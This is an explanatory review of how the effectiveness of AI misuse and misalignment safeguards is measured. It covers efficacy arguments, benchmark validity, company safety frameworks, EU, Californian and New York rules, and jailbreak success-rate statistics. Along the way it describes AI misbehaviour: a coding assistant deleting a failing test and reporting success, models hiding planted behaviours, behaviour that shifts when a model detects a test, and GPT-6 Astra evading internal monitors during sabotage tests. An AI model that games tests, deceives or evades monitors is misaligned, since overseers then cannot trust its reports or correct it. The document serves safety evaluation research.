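# Measuring whether AI misuse and misalignment safeguards work

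## What it means to show that a safeguard works

In AI safety, a safeguard (or mitigation) is a measure meant to lower the risk from an AI system. The companies that build the most capable language models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use many safeguards at once. They train models to refuse certain requests, screen conversations with separate programs, limit who gets access, and watch for abuse after release. Methods for measuring whether these safeguards work are still new and unsettled. Developers describe their safeguards at length but seldom make an evidence-based case for how much a given safeguard lowers a given risk.

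In the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) separate two goals of technical safeguards: preventing misuse and preventing malfunctions. A misuse safeguard works against people who want the system's help to cause harm. Someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account, and the chatbot declines because its developer trained it to. An alignment intervention is training, or some other change, that should stop the system itself from acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a program that fails a test, and the assistant deletes the test and reports success. Training that makes this rarer is an alignment intervention. ("Malfunction" is the broader word, since it also covers plain factual errors.)

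A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Training alone does not stop all jailbreaks, so developers add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and block the harmful ones. Developers find out what still gets through by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Red teams also look for misalignment, usually by building situations in which a model could cheat or deceive and watching what it does.

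Developers report some of this work in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had one by November 2025.

### The four steps of an efficacy argument

An efficacy argument is an evidence-based case that a safeguard lowers a stated risk by a stated amount or to a stated level. It requires four steps.

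1. It names a threat. For misuse, that means who is trying to do what, with how much skill, time and money. For misalignment, it means which behaviour, in which situations.
2. It measures an effect: how far attackers get against the safeguard, or how often the model still misbehaves.
3. It compares that result with the same system without the safeguard.
4. It gives reasons to think that the result carries over from the test to real use.

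If a model deceives its users in 2% of test cases after a round of training, we can't tell whether the training helped without knowing the rate before. Tests of misuse safeguards also need a baseline for what attackers can do without the model, because an attacker who fails with the model can still turn to a search engine or a textbook. The model's uplift is what it adds to those other tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people do on a task with and without the model.

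A company could write in its system card that it applies classifiers to requests for malicious code and red-teams those classifiers extensively. That statement would be true whether the classifiers stopped nearly every attacker or almost none.

Now suppose the company also specifies the threat, which is people without security training who want ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It recruits 90 people without security training and gives them a week to complete a harmless stand-in for the task on a closed network. Thirty use the model without the classifier, and 18 succeed. Thirty use the model with the classifier, and 6 succeed. The remaining thirty have only a search engine, and 5 succeed. So the classifier cuts the success rate from 60% to 20%, and the model's uplift over a search engine from 43 percentage points to about 3.

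The groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the classifier's effect runs from 17 to 63 points, and the remaining uplift could be more than 20 points. The company must also explain why results from amateurs who spent a week on a stand-in task are relevant to criminals who have months and can trade jailbreaks. Ideally, it would write down in advance what its abuse reports should show over the next six months if the inference is right. Critics could dispute all of this, but they would have specific claims to address.

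The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, asks for something close to this. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for misuse safeguards. Developers should state what the safeguards must achieve and against which threat actors, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they suffice, plan regular reassessment, and justify the claim that the evidence and plan together are enough. Reassessment matters because a new jailbreak can invalidate a result that was sound at release. The institute also wants third parties to gather the evidence or at least assess it. Current practice falls short of this. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes existing evaluations as a "patchwork of evidence" that is often hard to connect to real decisions.

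### What validating a metric requires

The second step assumes that the metric measures the right thing. Specialists call this validity, and it has to be demonstrated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares safety scores with temperature readings. A thermometer's scale has physical anchors, such as the freezing point of water, so anyone can check the instrument. Most safety scores have no such anchor. Halving a model's toxicity score need not halve its users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 79% rely on simple pass-or-fail rates, while 81% test only for risks that their designers had specified beforehand. Jailbreak success rates have further measurement problems.

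Validating a metric starts with cases where the tester already knows the right answer and can check whether the metric finds it. Misalignment researchers have begun to create such cases. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Since the researchers know what each model is hiding, they can count how often an auditing method uncovers it. They found that tools that did well in isolation often failed to help an AI agent carry out a whole audit. Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained, and behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations. A method that finds planted flaws may therefore do worse on the unknown number of flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.

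For misuse, a known true case would be a model response that qualified people have confirmed would or would not help an attacker. Confirming this is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed take the "true" answer from an automated labeller or another language model. Without some outside check on those labels, a high score shows only that one model's outputs match another's labels.

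Validation also requires agreement between testers, known as *inter-rater reliability*. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as a necessary condition for a valid score, alongside construct validity, which is whether the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. When Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, their AI judge gave exactly the same rating as a human expert on 77% of 30 sampled responses. Most of the disagreements came where the expert had inferred an unstated meaning. The problem is harder in red teaming. If one team breaks a safeguard in an afternoon and another, with the same access and budget, makes no progress in a month, the result largely measures the teams. Even when judges agree, they may all be wrong because they share a blind spot.

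The hardest requirement is that the score predict what happens outside the test. One obstacle is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence signalling an alignment test lowered average willingness to start a war by 13.43 points on a 100-point scale, with a decrease in all 20 models. Most evaluations contain subtler cues, so the size of the shift may differ elsewhere, but a shift in this direction would make a safeguard look better than it is.

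Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined how well research on misalignment meets this requirement. They assessed whether each of 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation measures the intended property, covers its full scope, and produces findings that hold in real deployment. Three raters scored every study independently and settled differences by majority vote. None of the 19 received a high rating for whether its findings hold in real deployment. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve a high rating for the most dangerous properties, since they can't let a model replicate itself across the internet to test whether it would.

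More common failures, however, can be predicted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. It counts the misbehaviour in those replies, records the counts as forecasts, and compares them with real traffic after the model's release. When a behaviour's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's older test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories that both methods cover, the forecasts had the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test.

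The method's other results were mixed. Forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but for GPT-5.4 the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. One behaviour occurred at a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The method suits failures that are frequent in ordinary use, and Williams and colleagues still regard adversarial tests as crucial for rare, severe failures, which may not appear in a sample of everyday conversations.

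Even with a sound test result, estimating risk requires knowing how often the situation comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Those rates look similar, but the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The calculation is crude, and it would badly misrepresent the risk from a determined attacker who repeats one rare request until it succeeds.

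*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a claim should apply only to the level at which testers collected the evidence. For example, tests of a bare model don't by themselves support claims about a product that combines the model with other software and puts it in front of users.

### Uncertain effectiveness and missing metrics

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing the field has to an official summary of the evidence. It began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the UK, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advise its writers. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards "remains uncertain". They attribute this to the "limited availability of shared metrics and evaluation methods" and to the pace of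 development, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their own risk management, which found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

The same update includes a chart of developers' own figures for how often prompt injection succeeds. Prompt injection is an attack that uses specially designed inputs to get around safeguards. Success rates had fallen over time, but attackers with ten tries still got through about half the time. The field lacks a shared and validated way to translate a figure like that into an amount of risk.

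In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. They describe an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and behaviour in the world, and they find limited evidence that risk management practices work in reality. Developers also vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, they write. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include newer work such as OpenAI's simulated deployments.

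### Two explanations for the silence

Developers may publish so few arguments that their safeguards work because no validated way of measuring effectiveness exists, and a careful company would rather list its safeguards than attach an invented number to them. Or they may be using the lack of validated measures as an excuse. A company that says the science isn't ready saves the cost of testing, keeps its launch date, and avoids publishing a figure that a competitor or a court could use against it. Bengio and colleagues list problems that fit both explanations. They cite gaps in scientific understanding and, separately, the information that developers keep to themselves and the competitive pressure to release quickly.

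Developers might not publish a full argument that a safeguard works because they lack the methods, or because publishing it would be inconvenient. Either reason would explain a missing argument, so its absence alone can't show which is right, but the parts left out can help. If developers lack the methods, we would expect them to omit the hard steps, especially the inference from test results to real use, and still publish the easy ones. They need no new science to name the threat, run the same test with the safeguard switched off, or report how many people attacked it and for how long. If the reason is inconvenience, we would expect some of these easy steps to be missing too, particularly where the results might embarrass the developer.

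Comparing companies with outsiders is another way to check whether the problem is scientific or a matter of convenience. If it is scientific, academics and government institutes with good access should get stuck at the same points as the companies. If it is convenience, they should get further than the companies' own publications do, or else have trouble getting access. A company that lacks only methods should also report a usable technique in its system cards within a release or two of the technique's invention, and publish its bad results along with its good ones. A company guided by convenience may leave a technique unused until a law, a rival's disclosure or a public failure forces it to act, and the results it publishes should lean towards the flattering ones.

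A shortage of measurement methods may partly result from developers' own choices, since they decide much of what gets spent on measurement. A company can also have good reason not to publish details of a safeguard, which may be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. The AI Security Institute allows for this by suggesting that developers show the full justification to relevant third parties and publish a redacted version. A reviewer who asked for the full justification could then tell secrecy from a lack of methods, because a company that lacked the methods would have no finished argument to hand over.

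## What safety frameworks and laws ask developers to prove

A safety framework is a natural place for a company to commit to showing that its safeguards work, because the company can set the standard of proof before it has a particular model to launch. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve that had been published. Six other companies that had promised frameworks, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

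The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. It scores safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

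These grades are for written promises, so a company with good internal practices but a short document scores badly, while one that promises a lot and delivers little scores well. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card (its name for a system card), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Some of the documents have also changed since they were graded, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve documents it graded, the one from the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

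### Evidence that safeguards are sufficient

Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair two thresholds. Once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of measured effectiveness. The company should then show that meeting the second threshold keeps the risk below the most it will accept. Three of the criteria require evidence that security against model theft, misuse safeguards, and measures against loss of control meet their thresholds. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down a system.

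Amazon scored highest on security, with 50%. It verifies some of its protections with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software behaves as specified. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

The highest score for evidence on misuse safeguards was 25%, which six companies shared. Meta was one of them, although it commits to stress-testing these safeguards only for models "not being considered for external release". OpenAI also scored 25%, although it lists possible ways to assess whether the safeguards work without committing to any of them. Only OpenAI and G42 describe having outsiders verify that misuse safeguards are sufficient, and both keep the option of not doing so. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising that external evaluators may write their reports independently and without suppression.

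OpenAI scored 50% on evidence for measures against loss of control, and the other eleven companies scored 10% or less. The 50% looks generous, because OpenAI earned it by listing properties it would want to establish, such as a model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues describe these as behavioural goals more than measurable thresholds, and listing a goal doesn't show that anyone has met it.

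Among safeguards, the frameworks scored lowest on measures against loss of control, with a median of 6%. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its future models are safe but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" and chose not to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds, on the grounds that they were exploratory. Uuk and colleagues' findings suggest that the frameworks are about as far along on loss of control as the research is.

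### Missing science or missing effort

Stelling and colleagues write that low scores "may be natural given the nascency of AI risk management". Their benchmark is deliberately aspirational and draws on industries that had decades to learn from accidents.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate that a hypothetical company adopting the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, which includes risk committees and audits. There the hypothetical company would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, which includes setting tolerable levels of risk and thresholds for safeguards, the figures are 28% and 17%. They suggest that companies may be failing to adopt good governance practices that already exist, whereas good risk analysis practices may still need to be developed.

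The best score for evidence on misuse safeguards is only 25%, but that is weak evidence that the science is missing, even though the reasoning above would class this as an innovation problem. The best score would be just as low if every company could provide the evidence but none wanted to commit to it in writing. The scoring also rates "we may" lower than "we will", so a company could raise its score by wording its commitments more firmly, without any scientific advance.

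The revisions to two frameworks are more telling. In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having external red teams test its safeguards. The August version dropped this, and offered only that xAI "may" show unredacted documents to vetted outsiders. Google DeepMind's earlier framework listed the information it would use to check its safeguards after release, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing. The next version replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". Each company had already written the stronger commitment, so a lack of methods can't explain why the weaker one took its place. (Stelling and colleagues allow that internal practice may have stayed the same, or even improved.)

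Under its May 2025 framework, for models that need its third tier of safeguards, Anthropic must specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and must review performance against it. This commits the company to the hardest step of an efficacy argument, which is getting from test results to real use. Anthropic has also published a report arguing that its safeguards against biological weapons are sufficient.

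Immature science probably explains why companies set no defensible maximum for risk and have so little on loss of control. It's a much worse explanation for why outside testing is optional.

### OpenAI's Safeguards Report

On paper, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires most of an argument that safeguards work. OpenAI first identifies how a model could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then picks safeguards for each of these pathways and chooses, for every safeguard, a method of measuring efficacy and a threshold to meet.

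Staff collect the results in a Safeguards Report. It should include "details about the efficacy of those safeguards", an assessment of the remaining risk, and any notable limitations. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

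OpenAI promises the public less. For models above the framework's "High" capability threshold, it will publish information about the safeguards it has implemented, but it may redact or summarise this to protect safety or intellectual property. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, adds that OpenAI will keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each major model. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI planned to release the reports themselves at every launch, but OpenAI's own wording doesn't include that commitment.

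GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, when it still had only preliminary evidence about Astra, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. It also announced that it would revise the framework. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

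That sentence is the conclusion of a Safeguards Report. Some of the supporting evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the model on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which other AI systems had written to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes the result better evidence of general robustness. OpenAI also tested attackers that adjust their approach over several turns of conversation. The model resisted 99.79% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%.

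To test for misalignment, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

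This is much more than a list of safeguards, but the jailbreak tests cover the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections that surround it in the product. OpenAI writes that these protections make jailbreaking "much more difficult", but the tests don't measure their effect. The tests also compare Astra with older models. A model can be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor and still pose more risk if a successful attacker can do much more with it, and Astra's hacking abilities had grown a great deal. To weigh the change in jailbreak resistance against the growth in hacking ability, a reader would need the assessment of remaining risk, which the framework requires in the internal report but lets OpenAI summarise or redact in public.

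*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticises the methods OpenAI suggests for assessing whether alignment interventions work. Several rely on observing how the model behaves in tests. A model that intended to subvert its safeguards could behave well almost all the time and take a catastrophic action only rarely, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence against that threat. The objection is sound and applies to nearly every developer.

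### xAI's numeric criteria

xAI (2025) took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which set two public pass marks. To deploy a system, xAI required that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and that it be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to the guide to Inspect Evals' *MASK*, the benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

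Stelling and colleagues report that no company specified a measurable threshold for its misuse safeguards, but the first of xAI's criteria appears to be one. It is a poor threshold, for reasons that also apply to other safety scores.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the framework, describes how the company measures a rate of this kind. It wrote a broad set of requests that show clear criminal intent and translated them into several languages, for a total of thousands of queries. Another model then graded whether Grok had refused. xAI repeated the test with jailbreaks added.

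Suppose a test set contains 4,000 queries. One model answers all 150 that concern a particular class of weapon and refuses the rest, for an answer rate of 3.75%. Another answers 250 queries scattered across many subjects, a rate of 6.25%, but gives only information available in a public library. The criterion would pass the first model and fail the second, even though the first is more dangerous, and measuring the rates more precisely wouldn't help. The rate also depends on who wrote the queries. Results from queries that openly state a criminal purpose are little evidence of how a model would respond to someone who hides it.

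In the framework, xAI also quantified the harm it wanted to prevent as more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It did not explain why an answer rate of 1 in 20 would keep the risk of such harm acceptably low when 1 in 10 would not. Nine of the twelve companies, including xAI, scored 10% or less for justifying their thresholds with this kind of explanation.

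The MASK criterion, which xAI used to decide whether the risk of loss of control was acceptable, is even less closely related to that risk. A model could pass while lying in 49% of the test cases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That may be slightly too strong, since people who oversee a model rely on its answers being honest. But a low rate of lying under pressure from a prompt is not much evidence about whether a model would work against its developers, which is a different behaviour.

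Even so, a published number lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its word, which they could not do with a promise to keep risks "acceptable". When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it wrote that the model's MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because few people would use it as a general assistant. The LessWrong version of the same post points out that the criterion made no exception for coding models, and criticizes xAI for never stating whether it had met the misuse threshold.

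xAI has since removed both criteria. A later version of its framework, written to comply with California's law, still referred to "quantitative thresholds". The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) contains no numeric criterion for accepting a risk and does not mention MASK. Instead, xAI promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" and to include safety margins. This passage matches word for word one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how OpenAI meets its legal obligations. OpenAI's document goes on to describe tiers for three of its four risk categories, while xAI's framework describes none.

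xAI does still publish results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. Without a pass mark, however, no result can count as a failure.

### Duties under European, Californian and New York law

Legislators have begun to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. The three sets of rules differ most in what they let the public see.

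| | Published | Sent only to a regulator | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and of reports on each model, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports | The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | The framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | In force since 1 January 2026 |
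| New York, RAISE Act | The framework and information about each new model | Incident reports, due within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to argue that their safeguards work. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories must use safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must also assess how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people can get around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

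For each model, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI says it documents such a justification and considers at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. The public gets a summary, from which a company can remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken a safeguard, so outside researchers may not have read the company's full argument that its safeguards work.

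To deal with immature methods, the code sensibly calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty about both the evaluations and the safeguards. A company that can't measure a safeguard well should therefore have to leave a larger margin. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin, and companies have considerable latitude in defining their risk tiers. OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and is still developing an approach to it.

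California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they apply safeguards against catastrophic risk, how they review whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment, and how they use third parties to assess effectiveness. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For each new model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

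The statute requires a developer to describe an approach and then follow it. A developer that openly describes a weak way of checking its safeguards, and follows it, has complied. The statute deals with immature methods by leaving the choice of method to the developer, who must explain how the framework takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer may make redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify them and keep the unredacted version for five years.

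SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as breaking a framework. A violation would be easier to prove if the company had promised an answer rate below 1 in 20 than if it had promised to take appropriate measures.

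New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required appropriate safeguards and barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. A court applying that version might have had to decide whether a safeguard was good enough without an agreed way to measure it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers must publish and follow a framework that covers their safeguards, but they again largely choose their own methods. The amended act also adds an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

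## What a jailbreak success rate measures

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 applied to a rate of this kind. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra give the reverse, the share of attacks that failed. Researchers mostly use ASRs to compare a model with its predecessor, for example, or a system with and without a safeguard. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine when such comparisons are sound and conclude that many published ones are not. They all work at Microsoft, and presented the argument as a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

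### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an example from medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages as estimates of survival in a wider population, including future patients. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

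An ASR is likewise an estimate of a probability, and researchers need a threat model to specify which one. Chouldechova and colleagues give a threat model three parts:

- The success criterion settles which responses count as successes. It amounts to the verdict of an ideal expert who applies a written policy.
- The goal distribution covers which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often.
- The conditions include what attackers know about the system, what access they have and how many times they may try.

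An actual test uses a judge (a person or program that labels each response) in place of the ideal expert, and a fixed list of prompts in place of the goal distribution.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, do not meet this requirement. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each ASR is a good estimate of the probability it is meant to measure. A bigger sample does not guarantee either, because it only reduces chance variation.

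### How many tries the attacker gets

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of incoherence from a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported an ASR of 0.89 for their own attack on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established attack called GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But it sampled 392 responses for each harmful goal (8 from each of 49 model settings) and passed the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got one response per goal.

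Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of achieving its goal on each try. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The attack would therefore score about 0.98 if the measure is whether any of the 392 tries succeeds, but 0.01 if it is the share of tries that succeed.

Both ways of counting are valid. A patient attacker can easily make 392 attempts, so the generous count may be closer to real misuse. But comparing attacks that were counted differently can't show which is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would count GCG as successful if any of 392 candidates from its own search succeeded.

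They also repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts, this time drawing 49 responses at each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 0.2 at all but the most random settings, but the share of goals with at least one success in 49 tries kept rising as the output became more random. The added randomness gave many prompts that had almost never worked a small chance of working on each try, which made at least one success in 49 tries more likely.

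An average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt. Two systems could each fail on 20% of single attempts for different reasons. In one, a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, so trying a prompt 49 times achieves no more than trying it once. In the other, every prompt has a 20% chance of working on each attempt, so 49 attempts almost always produce a success. OpenAI's report that Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections is ambiguous in the same way. The remaining 0.21% may be a few injections that always work, in which case repeating any of the others won't help. But if every injection has a 0.21% chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who makes 500 attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

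With enough tries, an attacker may not need a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per goal but giving the plain, unmodified prompts only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models they tested, the plain prompts had a success rate of 0.31 and the best jailbreak 0.88. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain prompts 50 times each, with the model set to give unusually varied output, and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Many of the other jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' comparison scored below 0.6.

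Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the 0.83 is not a guide to current products, some of which have safeguards that limit the number of tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If a company suspends an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with one account never gets 392 tries. A test that doesn't account for suspensions will miss that benefit.

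Giving every attack the same number of tries helps when comparing them, but it doesn't produce a single correct ranking. *Fair ASR* (2026) re-ran 11 attacks with equal numbers of calls to the target model. The ranking changed with the number of calls allowed, and some simple attacks did about as well as elaborate ones. Reporting success rates at several call limits would be more informative.

### "Harmful" prompts that broke no policy

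Even when two ASRs measure comparable probabilities, the prompts can be a poor sample of harmful requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with 10 in each of 16 categories. In some categories, including adult content, the prompts succeeded 80% to 94% of the time without a jailbreak. One of the adult-content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which those policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

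Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in that category against the policy OpenAI probably had at the time. One prompt clearly called for a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many of the prompts could be read as asking only whether the model is able to do something. When one asked for help with a large number of campaign posts, Llama 3 asked for more information. It refused the prompt that clearly called for a violation.

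Prompts like these distort tests of safeguards as well as tests of attacks. A developer could lower its ASR on such a list by training a model to refuse requests for dating advice, which would make the model less useful without making it safer.

Claims that a model is weaker in one area than another are also doubtful, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts across categories. The prompts in one category may be much harder than those in another.

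### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judging errors when the attacker has one try per goal:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability that an attack succeeds, according to the ideal expert. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures the judge labels as successes. E(ASR) is the success rate the test would report on average.

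In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable (α = 0.5) and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. The following error rates would produce these scores. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The second system would seem much easier to attack, although only the judge's error rates differ.

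Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But it requires separate error rates for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues write that jailbreak studies rarely report them.

The formula shows how judge errors affect comparisons of a system with and without a safeguard. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured improvement will be too small but will have the right sign, as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the safeguard changes the style of the responses, the error rates can change too, and a useless safeguard may appear to work. If a safeguard stops nearly everything, α is close to zero and the ASR is close to the FPR, so the ASR mostly reflects the judge's false positives.

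False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful and a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. After 392 tries per goal, the reported ASR would be 98%.

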